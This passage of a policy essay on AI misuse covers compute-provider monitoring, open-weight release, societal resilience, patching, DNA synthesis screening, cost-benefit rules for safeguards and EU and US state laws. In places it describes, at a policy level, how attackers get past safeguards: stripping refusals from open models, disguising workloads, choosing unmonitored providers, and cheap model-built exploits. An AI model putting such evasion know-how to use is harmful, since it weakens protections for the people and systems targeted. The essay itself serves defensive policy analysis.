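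Monitoring patterns of use faces a similar difficulty. Ansari's hardware paper cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But they only had to tell training apart from other computing, and nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Telling a criminal's hacking agent from a programmer's coding agent is harder, because both may read files and run programs all night. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse will need enough computing to stand out. One of Anthropic's tests supports them, because its bill was too small for any provider to notice. Kumari reports that in this test a smaller version of GLM-5.3, given public information about known flaws, built a browser exploit in eight hours of work that cost $20.40.

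Spikes in usage are much easier to interpret when the account is stolen. If criminals run up $100,000 in charges in a day on a small company's account, the jump is obvious and the owner will want to know, so there is little conflict with privacy.

Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring content with automated software that keeps logs only when a very precise classifier detects a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. On rented chips, the software would have to look inside the customer's own system. Confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of the hardware, might eventually let a program check the text without showing it to the provider's staff. Ansari rates one use of this technology, proving which model produced an answer, as near-term. Goemans and colleagues still question whether providers could lawfully and profitably monitor content on the scale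 required. A bank or hospital might move to a provider that doesn't monitor content.

The signals are more useful together. Goemans and colleagues describe a provider that inspects specific logs only after a classifier returns a worrying result and computing use spikes, and leaves the customer alone if the activity fits a verified, legitimate purpose. The identity check matters because an honest security firm could easily trigger both other signals.

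None of this affects people who run a model on their own hardware, and Ansari finds none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a capable state running its own systems. The individual ratings are approximate, since a second rater checked only seven and agreed on five, but the general conclusion is convincing. Computing providers can make misuse harder for attackers who need to rent hardware, and fewer attackers will need to as models become more efficient.

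### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release can point to benefits that hosted services don't offer. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. A company can adapt one to its work without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. AISI also needs access to model parameters for some of its safety research.

Open models also help defenders. Independent security testers can use them for work that closed models block, without qualifying for a trusted-access programme. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release of GLM-5.3 but accept that the model's abilities can help people secure their systems.

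Those who would restrict release reply that attackers get the same abilities and that nobody can take them back. This is a strong argument for caution about a model that is well ahead of every other open model. Releasing it too early may do permanent harm, whereas researchers and defenders can keep using older open models if its developer waits six months.

However, restricting releases works only if the leading developers comply. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Kimi K3 then overtook it, and Irregular later got its strongest result for an open model from GLM-5.3. All three models come from Chinese companies. An American ban on releasing such models would deprive defenders of American alternatives, while attackers could still use the Chinese models.

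Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that the US government will impose a ban if a frightening open model appears before officials have a better option. They think such a ban might even cover open models running on American servers. To avoid this, they want CAISI to develop tests for open models now that assume attackers will remove the built-in safeguards. They concede that the bar for clearing a model could be prohibitively high under such tests.

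Under such a test, the developer could rely on little but the inability argument. It would have to show that the model can't provide dangerous help even when its refusals are removed and the attacker has a good scaffold and a large computing budget. Capability thresholds therefore matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A developer can add filters and account monitoring to a hosted model whatever its capability rating, but it has little control over an open model after releasing it.

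Regulators could limit the burden by reserving strict tests for models more capable than any open model already available, since another model of the same ability adds little risk. But a developer could then get past the test by releasing a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. Regulators would also need to set a fixed level of danger above which even a small improvement counts, and to do so before any open model reached it.

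## Protecting targets whichever model the attacker uses

When an attacker runs a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw, only the safeguards around the target remain. A hospital with up-to-date software is harder to break into whether the intruder uses Claude, a modified copy of GLM-5.3 or no AI at all. These safeguards don't depend on capability thresholds, because the people who run them don't need to know anything about the attacker's model.

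*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach adaptation and compares it with climate policy, where governments try to limit warming and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. Adaptation reduces the harm AI causes without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Bernardi and colleagues also want controls on models but, like Toner, expect those controls to become harder to sustain.

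Societal resilience is society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, whichever model the attacker used. Bernardi and colleagues emphasise that this takes continuing work, in which people identify a threat, choose and implement a response, check whether it helped and start again. Capability tests help at the start of this cycle by showing which attacks to prepare for, but a city can install backup power without waiting for a model to reach the High capability threshold.

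### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe how a harmful use of AI leads to an initial harm and then to a wider impact. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, either by making it harder or by making punishment more credible. Defence reduces the initial harm if somebody tries anyway. Remedy limits the wider impact.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the group wants to cut off a city's electricity. Governments can cooperate to track and prosecute such groups, and operators can watch for intruders who are still exploring the network (avoidance). An attack may still fail because the operator has already repaired the flaw the group planned to use, or because another company has passed on a warning (defence). If the power goes out, hospitals can run on generators while engineers follow a restart plan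 they have practised (remedy). The generators also help after a storm, so the city benefits from buying them even if no terrorist ever attacks.

The same steps apply to a biological threat, although Bernardi and colleagues don't work through one. Suppose someone wants to cause an outbreak of a known disease. As an avoidance step, companies that sell the necessary materials can check their customers. If the person releases the pathogen anyway, vaccination and protective equipment can reduce the number of people infected at first. Disease monitoring then helps doctors notice the outbreak early, and treatments can limit the deaths.

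Toner lists several preparations of this kind, including a universal flu vaccine, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly increase production. She says she is not an expert in biosecurity and offers the list as a sketch. A broad antiviral is attractive mainly because no one has to predict which virus an attacker will choose.

### Making a break-in less profitable

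Many organisations have relied on skilled attackers being too few to target them. To replace that protection, Irregular recommends design principles from industries where a failure can kill people. Under separation of privilege, each account can reach only what its user needs, so an intruder who steals a receptionist's password can't open the payroll system. A fail-safe service shuts down or falls back to a safe state when part of it breaks, so one failure doesn't spread to the rest.

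The hypothetical attack described earlier cost $9,200 once a model had sped it up, and succeeded one time in ten. Suppose the target is a company that would pay $150,000 to get its data back. The attacker's expected return is the chance of success times the payment, minus the cost of the attack. In the table below, faster repairs halve the chance of success. Limited privileges and tested backups halve the payment, because the attacker reaches less data and the company can restore some of it without paying.

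| The company's defences | Chance of success | Payment | Expected return if the attack costs $9,200 | Expected return if it costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10% | $150,000 | $5,800 | $12,000 |
| Faster repairs | 5% | $150,000 | –$1,700 | $4,500 |
| Limited privileges and tested backups | 10% | $75,000 | –$1,700 | $4,500 |
| Both | 5% | $75,000 | –$5,450 | $750 |

At today's hypothetical price, either improvement alone would make the attack lose money. If better models cut the cost to $3,000, even both together wouldn't quite be enough, so the company would have to keep improving its defences. The calculation also assumes the attacker wants money. A state that wants to spy on the company, or a terrorist who wants to destroy it, may be willing to lose $5,450.

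When attackers have political aims, a government can try to reduce their political gain. Estonia has worked on this since a national-scale cyberattack in 2007. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Estonian officials, academics and businesspeople, argues that sustained campaigns against democracies usually aim to make the country look broken to its own citizens. The group wants the state to decide in advance which services must not fail, protect those first, and tell the public the truth quickly when something goes wrong. They don't think a country can stop every attack, so they aim to keep attacks from being decisive.

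### Repairing software before attackers exploit it

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix, tests it and installs it on the affected machines. The number of flaws found, such as the 129,000 that Glasswing members verified by July, is therefore a poor measure of safety.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme helps the maintainers of open-source software find and fix bugs. In an opening sprint, the security company Trail of Bits put 25 engineers on the work for five days. The programme found hundreds of bugs and produced dozens of patches in its first week, according to *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. A week is too short to judge a repair programme, and some of the bugs may have been minor. But if a project received 300 reports a week and could repair only 50, its backlog would grow by 250 a week, and anyone who stole the list could use it to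 attack the software.

The best-documented repair of 2026 took about two months and fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's maintainers led the repair, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how other companies, including the network provider Cloudflare, helped prepare protections before anyone announced the flaws.

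OpenAI has turned the experience into a five-stage process for flaws that affect many products at once, which Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) sets out:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a repair, then use frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many others get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example.
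3. The responders bring in governments.
4. The maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the repair comes out, the responders publish guidance and keep helping people install it.

Early notice is valuable, but each additional organisation told increases the risk of a leak. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of a leak would be about 2% with 20 organisations and 63% with 1,000. OpenAI proposes choosing which organisations to tell based on how many others they protect, how long they need to act and whether they can keep the details secret, with the maintainers making the final decision.

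Secrecy also stops protecting users once attackers find the flaw themselves. Another security company, Wiz, independently discovered both PHP flaws, so a capable attacker might have found them too. OpenAI expects many more findings like these in the coming months, and a process that takes several companies and governments two months will be hard to repeat for each one.

Once the repair is published, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong and attack organisations that haven't installed it. Raieste and colleagues write that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes to hours. Suppose half of the organisations that haven't yet installed a repair do so every two weeks. If attackers need 30 days to develop an exploit, about 23% of the organisations are still exposed when the attacks start. If attackers need only two days,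 91% are. Reducing that share to 23% would require half of the remaining organisations to install the repair every 22 hours.

Some machines will stay unpatched because they run old software versions that no longer get updates. OpenAI has asked for ideas on protecting these machines. It has also raised a more drastic possibility, that governments or operators might use a flaw to break into and repair machines they own or are authorised to manage, if they have lost normal access. Another idea it raises is permanently scanning the whole internet and either alerting website owners or repairing their systems for them. That could protect neglected machines, but whoever ran it would have extraordinary access to other people's computers, and a faulty automatic repair could break thousands of services at once.

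### AI for defenders

On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that models capable of serious attacks would be widely available in months. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* notes that the agencies mostly recommended familiar measures, such as patching faster and controlling access. Some outside experts didn't consider the models a wholly new threat.

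The agencies also encouraged organisations to use AI to defend themselves. In *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, Murray agrees that AI can find flaws and check repairs. But he warns that an organisation that doesn't know which of its systems face the internet should find that out first, and he compares using AI without such basics to putting a robot guard dog at an unlocked door. In the longer run, he wants engineers to build software that is secure by construction, which would leave fewer flaws to find.

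Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders "can't use AI in the same way attackers can". One likely reason is that an attacker's agent can crash a server and move on, whereas a hospital's security agent must not switch off the machine that holds the patient records. Defenders therefore have to check their agents' work in places where attackers don't need to.

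### The August letter and OpenAI's blueprint

On 27 August OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. CBS News reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* that the letter had more than 100 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The signatories argue that attacks will become much more common within months and that defenders have limited time to prepare. The table shows their main requests.

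| Group | What the signatories want it to do |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat cyber defence as urgently as a major incident, repair the riskiest weaknesses first, and find other protections for systems it can't patch without disrupting essential services |
| Security and technology companies | Test defences continuously against frontier models, and help operators of critical infrastructure install tools and check repairs |
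| Governments | Pay for defence at essential services that lack staff or money, share intelligence, widen trusted access and punish attackers |
| Frontier AI companies | Provide model access, money, training and practical help, and make AI agents' identities traceable |

TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* points out that the letter has no deadlines or binding commitments. The measures in the first row would also fall most heavily on organisations that don't build AI, and several signatories sell the tools those organisations would need. The advice may still be right, but a small water company could fairly ask who will pay for it.

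OpenAI went further on 21 October with *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint for governments. It proposes that governments legally require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control. These duties could apply even if no model had been found to reach a threshold. OpenAI also wants public investment in defence, and it blames some of the danger on decades-old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance and recovery.

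US Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, had already set up a clearinghouse led by the Treasury to coordinate the discovery and repair of flaws. The Cipher Brief reports that the order also encourages the use of defensive AI at rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order can direct federal agencies to help these institutions, but it has much less power to make a private company install a repair.

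### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA by sending a sequence to a company that manufactures it, and the company can stop a dangerous order. In synthesis screening, software compares the ordered sequence with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. Specialists review unclear cases, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.

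Screening doesn't depend on which model the customer used, but software that looks for resemblance to known threats is less reliable against new ones. Better biological design tools could therefore make it less effective unless the companies keep updating it.

Much of this screening is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to screen both sequences and customers, and the group has estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. They may stop less than 80% of dangerous orders, because someone planning harm would prefer a company that doesn't screen, just as a blocked user looks for a less protected chatbot.

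The United States, Britain and the EU have different rules, and at the end of 2025 none had a general law in force requiring every provider to screen.

- **United States:** President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a federal framework the following year. It required recipients of federal research money to buy from providers that screen, which left out purchases with private money. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline.
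- **United Kingdom:** The government published guidance in October 2024 that recommends screening of orders and customers. Providers can choose whether to follow it.
- **European Union:** The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The Parliament and member states had to agree before these could become law.

Officials in Washington and Brussels were still working on their rules at that point, so the situation in late 2026 may be different. A duty on providers would protect more than a condition on research grants, because it would cover private customers as well as universities. It would still need cooperation between countries, since customers can order from abroad.

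### Who pays, and how long it takes

The most practical objection to relying on resilience is that AI improves faster than institutions do. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers. A hospital can't replace an old scanner in the few months it takes open models to catch up. Toner thought in 2025 that society could already foresee models that help novices create known pathogens, and should have begun preparing for them.

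The usual reply is that an organisation can work in stages, for example by disconnecting an old machine from the internet this week and replacing it later. Raieste and colleagues likewise start with the few services a country can't do without. Working in stages makes the task manageable, but it leaves whatever comes later exposed for longer, including the ordinary organisations that cheaper attacks put at risk.

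The costs also fall on people who did little to create the risk. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes operators of essential services that have long lacked the money, staff and time for security. An AI company earns revenue from a new model, while a town that never uses it may have to spend more on protecting its water supply. Markets are also likely to provide too little defence, because a company that repairs shared software pays the whole cost while everyone who uses the software benefits.

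Several proposals would move some of the cost. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that a coalition of private companies help secure open-source software, small businesses and the old control systems of water and electricity suppliers, and that Congress fund nonprofits that repair flaws. Brundage's *Operation Patchlight* proposes $2.4 billion in direct US funding over three years for open-source code and critical infrastructure, plus contributions from industry. He argues that this would pay for itself if it improved infrastructure security even slightly. That is plausible given how much cyberattacks cost, but only if operators install the repairs the money buys. The public funding would average $800 million a year, less than the $1 billion OpenAI has offered in credits.

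### Harms that favour the attacker

Even a well-funded defender has to protect every entrance, while an attacker needs only one. Irregular adds that defenders must investigate each alarm, so cheap attacks can overwhelm them even when most of those attacks fail. AI can help sort the alarms, but Irregular expects it to help more by keeping basic controls in place everywhere. Each layer of defence lowers the return on the attacker's next attempt, so several modest layers can be worth having even though an attacker can get through any one of them.

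Remedies vary much more in how much harm they can undo. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again. A person whose face appears in a sexual deepfake may win compensation after thousands of people have seen it. In a pandemic, a vaccine that arrives after six months saves many lives but comes too late for those who have already died. When remedies can't fully undo the harm, later safeguards can't replace controls that stop the attempt, so limits on the most capable models keep much of their value.

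Protecting the target is more promising where the damage is reversible and defenders can fix a weakness once for everyone. A fix to PHP protects any website that installs it against both human and AI attackers. Romance fraud has no equivalent fix, because it exploits people's trust in someone who is kind to them. Banks can delay suspicious payments, but they will also delay some honest ones.

### Measuring resilience

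A year without attacks on a hospital doesn't prove that its new defences worked, because attackers may have had no interest in it. The August signatories suggest measuring how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their repairs work. These measures are all sensible, but counting protected organisations, though easiest, is probably the least informative, since a hospital can buy a tool and never configure it.

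A more direct method is to attack the target under controlled conditions. Epoch AI's Firefox test with GLM-5.3 measured one part of resilience this way, and showed that an attacker could reach users before the fix did. If Mozilla delivered its fixes sooner, a second test could show whether they reached users before an attacker could. Cities can measure recovery by switching off a system in a drill and timing how long it takes to restore service.

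Drills and test attacks cover only the dangers their designers thought to include, and nobody can run a realistic test of a pandemic. As with a capability test, the result of a test attack also depends on the model and budget, so testers have to repeat it as models improve.

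## Writing a policy that does not wait for a threshold

A misuse policy has to specify when each safeguard starts. Most developers base this on a capability rating, but they could instead compare the burden a safeguard imposes with the harm it prevents.

Here is a simple rule, invented as an illustration. Suppose a safeguard costs C dollars a year, counting the trouble it causes honest users. It stops a share e of the harm, but a share d of the adversaries it blocks go elsewhere and do as much harm there. The safeguard is worth having when

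Expected harm per year > C ÷ (e × (1 − d))

If e is 0.5 and d is 0.4, the safeguard prevents 30% of the harm. If it costs $30 million a year, it breaks even when expected harm is $100 million a year. A safeguard with the same effect that costs $3 million a year breaks even at $10 million. Each safeguard therefore becomes worthwhile at its own level of expected harm, whereas a capability threshold usually triggers a whole package at once.

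The result also depends on what other companies do. If rivals adopted the same safeguard and d fell to 0.1, the $30 million safeguard would break even at about $67 million. This is an argument for legal duties that bind every company. A second argument is that the company pays for the safeguard while most of the harm falls on other people, so a company that considered only its own finances would act too late.

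### Uncertain harm and late measurements

Nobody knows the expected harm from a model precisely. A developer might estimate a 90% chance of $20 million of harm in a year and a 10% chance of $1 billion. Expected harm is then $118 million, so the $30 million safeguard is worth its cost, even though the most likely outcome is far below the safeguard's break-even point. If the chance of the worse outcome is only 5%, expected harm falls to $69 million and the safeguard is no longer worth its cost.

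For a new model, no one can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a 2024 comment on a draft US government standard, Schuett, Williams and colleagues, like Koessler and colleagues, considered risk estimates too unreliable to decide a release. The same caution applies to the break-even rule when a safeguard is expensive.

It matters much less for the $3 million safeguard, which is worth having even if the developer is certain that harm will be only $20 million. This suggests that baseline safeguards should include those worth having at every plausible estimate of harm. People who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still agree on these.

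Measurements also arrive late. If harm doubles every year, and a developer needs six months to measure it and three more to install a safeguard, then waiting for the measured figure to reach $100 million delays the safeguard by nine months, when harm is about $168 million a year. To be on time, the developer would have to start work when the measured figure was about $59 million.

With steady growth, that nine-month delay costs only about $7 million after subtracting what the developer saves by not running the safeguard. But if somebody publishes a scaffold that raises harm to $1 billion a year overnight, it costs about $200 million. The case for running safeguards early therefore depends mostly on how likely sudden jumps in harm are, and the evidence on scaffolds and larger computing budgets makes them plausible.

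### What switches duties on in current law

Laws on general-purpose models use cruder triggers than this. In the EU, the 10²⁵-operation threshold only creates a presumption that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that define systemic risk. A provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities don't create systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel (activeMind.legal, *Article 51*). A finding about capability can therefore bring a model under the systemic-risk duties or release it from them, but those duties can start without one.

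Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, which reproduces part of the Act's introduction, defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as those models improve, so an ageing model could fall outside the definition while remaining just as useful to a criminal.

Outside the systemic-risk category, the Act requires little that would hinder misuse. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every provider: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The EU's ban on nudification systems goes further because it requires safeguards regardless of the model's size.

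California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the computing used when people run the model. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

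The details below come from three texts. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the California act. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote that state's RAISE Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is an earlier version of the bill and may differ in places from the act the governor signed in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

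| Trigger | Main duties | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | EU |
| More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | EU |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish intended uses and restrictions, report critical safety incidents, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | California, New York, Illinois |
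| More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | California, New York, Illinois (framework from 2028) |
| The same compute and revenue | File a statement of ownership and contacts | New York, Illinois |
| The same compute and revenue | Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois (from 2028) |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York as replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue. The revenue test still applies only to companies that train frontier models, so a high-revenue company that trains only small models has none of a large developer's duties.

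Almost none of the duties in the table require anyone to find that a model is dangerous, but most start at a set amount of training compute, which is also a threshold. In the three states, a large frontier developer must write a framework that defines capability thresholds and explains how it will apply mitigations based on its assessments. The strongest safeguards can therefore start even later, once a model reaches one of those capability thresholds.

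Incident reporting is the clearest example of a duty that does not depend on a capability finding. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours once they have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In all three states, developers must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

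The definition of an incident is narrow, however. Misuse generally counts only if a single incident leads to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. Most of the operations Anthropic has made public probably wouldn't qualify, even those in which Claude did nearly all the work.

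California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving less powerful models but don't require it. In New York and Illinois, fines for failing to report reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but they apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents but couldn't be fined under these provisions for failing to do so.

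California's legislature considered a wider law. A California State Assembly committee analysis says that, to address opposition concerns, legislators excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits that were due to start in 2030. The final act states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may call for more legislation. Starting in January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions.

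The three states are stricter about marginal risk. They exclude a model's help only if people can already find it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its own model's dangerous answers by showing that a rival's model gives them too.

### Four designs applied to one case

A hypothetical company with $800 million in revenue sells two models. It trained its flagship with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a cheaper model with 3 × 10²⁵, and it rated the cheaper one below High in cybersecurity based on its tests. A criminal group connects the cheaper model to ordinary hacking tools and steals data from 40 small businesses.

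In the three American states, this company is a large frontier developer because of its flagship model. It still does not have to report the attacks, because the acts require reports only about frontier models. In the EU, the cheaper model is above the compute threshold.

The table shows how four kinds of policy would deal with the group.

| Design | Before the company finds the group | After it finds the group | Main weakness here |
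|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds alone | No additional safeguards | The company retests the model and strengthens safeguards only if it reaches High | The company may owe nothing even after the attacks |
| The same strict safeguards for every model | Filters block most hacking help | The company closes the accounts | Honest security testers lose the same help |
| Baseline safeguards with escalation by capability | The company refuses plainly harmful requests and watches every account for patterns | It restricts this kind of work on this model while it retests | A patient group can avoid notice |
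| Duties on the company | A misuse team covers every model the company sells | The team follows its incident plan | The law may not fix what the plan contains |

Under a policy based only on thresholds, the company could spend nothing on safeguards until the model reached one. That is reasonable if misuse of the cheaper model is rare and mild. But after the thefts, the company could repeat its tests with the group's scaffold and correctly conclude that the model is still below High, since stealing from 40 small businesses is far from the severe harm that High describes. The company would then know that criminals were using its model, and its policy would not require it to change anything.

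Strict safeguards everywhere would probably stop more of the attacks, but they can fail the break-even rule by costing more than the harm they prevent. Suppose misuse of the cheaper model does $40 million of harm a year. Strict safeguards cost $30 million and stop 80% of the misuse, baseline safeguards cost $3 million and stop 50%, and 40% of the blocked adversaries go elsewhere in both cases. The strict safeguards prevent $19.2 million of harm, which is $10.8 million less than they cost. The baseline safeguards prevent $12 million, four times their cost.

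The company can use the same figures to decide when to escalate. Moving from the baseline to strict safeguards costs another $27 million and stops another 30% of the misuse, so it pays only if the harm would exceed $150 million. Without a baseline, strict safeguards would pay from $62.5 million. An effective baseline therefore lets honest users keep looser access for longer.

All of this depends on cheap measures being fairly effective. If the baseline stopped only 10% of the misuse, it would prevent $2.4 million of harm and wouldn't be worth even $3 million. In Anthropic's published cases, monitoring caught real adversaries, but some had been operating for months by then, and nobody has measured what share it misses.

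Goemans and colleagues use the term "entity governance" for duties on the company. Regulators would look at how a company makes decisions about risk, including who is accountable, how staff raise concerns and whether a safety team has real authority. Stricter versions would require companies to register or obtain authorisation. Such duties can also cover changes that don't involve a new model. For example, a company might have to review any product that lets an existing model reason for much longer, or assess a new scaffold for misuse before releasing it.

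In the example, a duty on the company would automatically cover the cheaper model and close the gap in the state laws. It would be much less useful if the group had downloaded an open-weight model, or if a developer, a reseller and a hosting company each handled part of the service. Goemans and colleagues regard entity governance as a foundation for more specific measures. It works well for enforcing a baseline, since someone in the company has to be responsible for running that baseline, but the law must still specify what the company must do.

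### What a baseline with escalation must contain

The baseline should cover every general-purpose model that a company hosts for customers, whatever its training compute. Companies that host other developers' open models should have the same duties, because they can see the same kinds of requests. OpenAI's October blueprint also proposed duties for hosts.

Schuett and colleagues advise regulators to state clearly what is included and what is excluded, and to leave some ambiguity in between. They estimated in 2024 that developers had already released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, so checking each one would be a lot of work. They also suggest that parts of the American guidance could apply to biological design tools, which may not be general-purpose models. A law that covered only chatbots would miss a program like MegaSyn.

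Account monitoring doesn't cover downloaded copies, so open-weight models need separate rules that apply before release. Schuett and colleagues recommend that developers assess the risks of highly capable open-weight models more extensively and keep a model closed if it is more capable than every existing model.

For hosted models, the minimum could be the safeguards already suggested for weak models (the fast classifier, account-level counts and plain refusals), plus suspending confirmed abusers and giving victims and other companies a way to report abuse. The policy should specify results as well as tools, for instance by requiring models to withstand publicly known jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's standard does.

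The policy then has to define what evidence triggers stronger safeguards. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, said that for almost every threat, it was becoming harder to argue that a model is incapable of causing the harm. Painter is the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that develops tests of dangerous capabilities. He suggested that triggers might have to rely on incident reports or measures of how people use models. He was partly thinking of AI that automates AI research, but the idea suits misuse well because providers already collect this kind of evidence.

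A test that can't rule out the next capability level should still be a trigger. So should a confirmed attack, a new scaffold that greatly improves the model's performance, or a credible warning from another company. Schuett and colleagues would also have developers report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. For example, an attacker might use a model to enter a hospital's network, but the hospital might notice before any data leave.

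Counting incidents can reward a company for not looking for them. If confirmed attacks lead to stricter and more expensive safeguards, a company with a weak investigations team will confirm fewer attacks and face fewer of those safeguards. An auditor could test the company's detection by opening mock accounts that imitate criminals. If the company caught 12 out of 20, its true detection rate for such accounts would probably be between 36% and 81%. If it had found nine real cases that year, the actual number might be anywhere from 11 to 25. Real criminals may be harder to catch than auditors who copy known methods, so even 25 could be too low.

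Escalation needs a deadline because delay does so much harm after a sudden jump in capability. A company could restrict the relevant kind of work within days, then keep the restriction for a month while it retests the model with the attackers' scaffold and budget. It wouldn't have to block every security question or restrict every model it sells.

Relaxing a safeguard also requires evidence. Three quiet months may mean that attackers have lost interest or that the safeguard is working, so the company should loosen one measure at a time and watch what happens. It should also loosen at a lower level of estimated harm than it tightens, so that small changes in the estimate don't keep switching the safeguard on and off. With the figures above, it might tighten at $150 million and loosen below $100 million.

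A rival's weaker safeguards shouldn't be enough to justify a developer relaxing its own. Painter describes an escape clause from the early proposals for threshold policies. It lets a developer continue if it thinks risk is already intolerably high and that stopping would make things worse, but the developer must notify the authorities, advocate government intervention and be open with its staff and the public. A company that had to do this would find it harder to use competition as a routine excuse.

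Small developers need lighter duties. Painter says some companies reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and that he had heard strong information security might take one such team's entire effort. Schuett and colleagues would let developers of less capable models analyse fewer threats in less detail, and would not expect a safety case for a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

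Exempting small companies from the basic safeguards would be a mistake, because an attacker who wants a capable, poorly protected model doesn't care how much its developer earns. A policy could instead cut small companies' paperwork and let them rely on screening by the cloud companies that host their models.

New York exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic work on AI models. All three states also define deployment to exclude sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation. A misuse baseline could similarly exempt a university laboratory that tests a model among its own staff, but apply if the university offered the model to the public.

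Illinois offers the best starting point for outside checks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. In Illinois, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the findings.

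The audit covers whether the developer complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Auditors of a misuse baseline would need to test the safeguards with mock accounts and current jailbreaks, as well as review documents.

### Would a universal baseline backfire?

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that duties on companies can turn into box-ticking exercises, and a universal baseline has the same problem. A company can run a classifier that catches almost nothing and truthfully report that it has one. Regulators can help prevent this by testing how well safeguards work instead of checking paperwork, although companies can then tune their filters to a published list of attacks. Regulators could change the attacks regularly and keep some secret. Companies would then be less sure of passing, so giving them a deadline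 for repairs after a first failure would be fairer than fining them immediately.

A second worry is that broad rules protect the largest companies. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at Texas Law, writes that large companies can pay lawyers to deal with uncertain rules, while small ones often can't. He argues that governments should concentrate on AI abilities that enable previously impossible or impractical attacks, and leave worse versions of familiar problems, such as deepfakes, mostly to existing law.

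He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $500,000 annual compliance bill would take 10% of revenue at a company earning $5 million, but only 0.1% at one earning $500 million. This is a good reason to keep the baseline short and to share its tools, perhaps through a publicly funded classifier that any developer can use.

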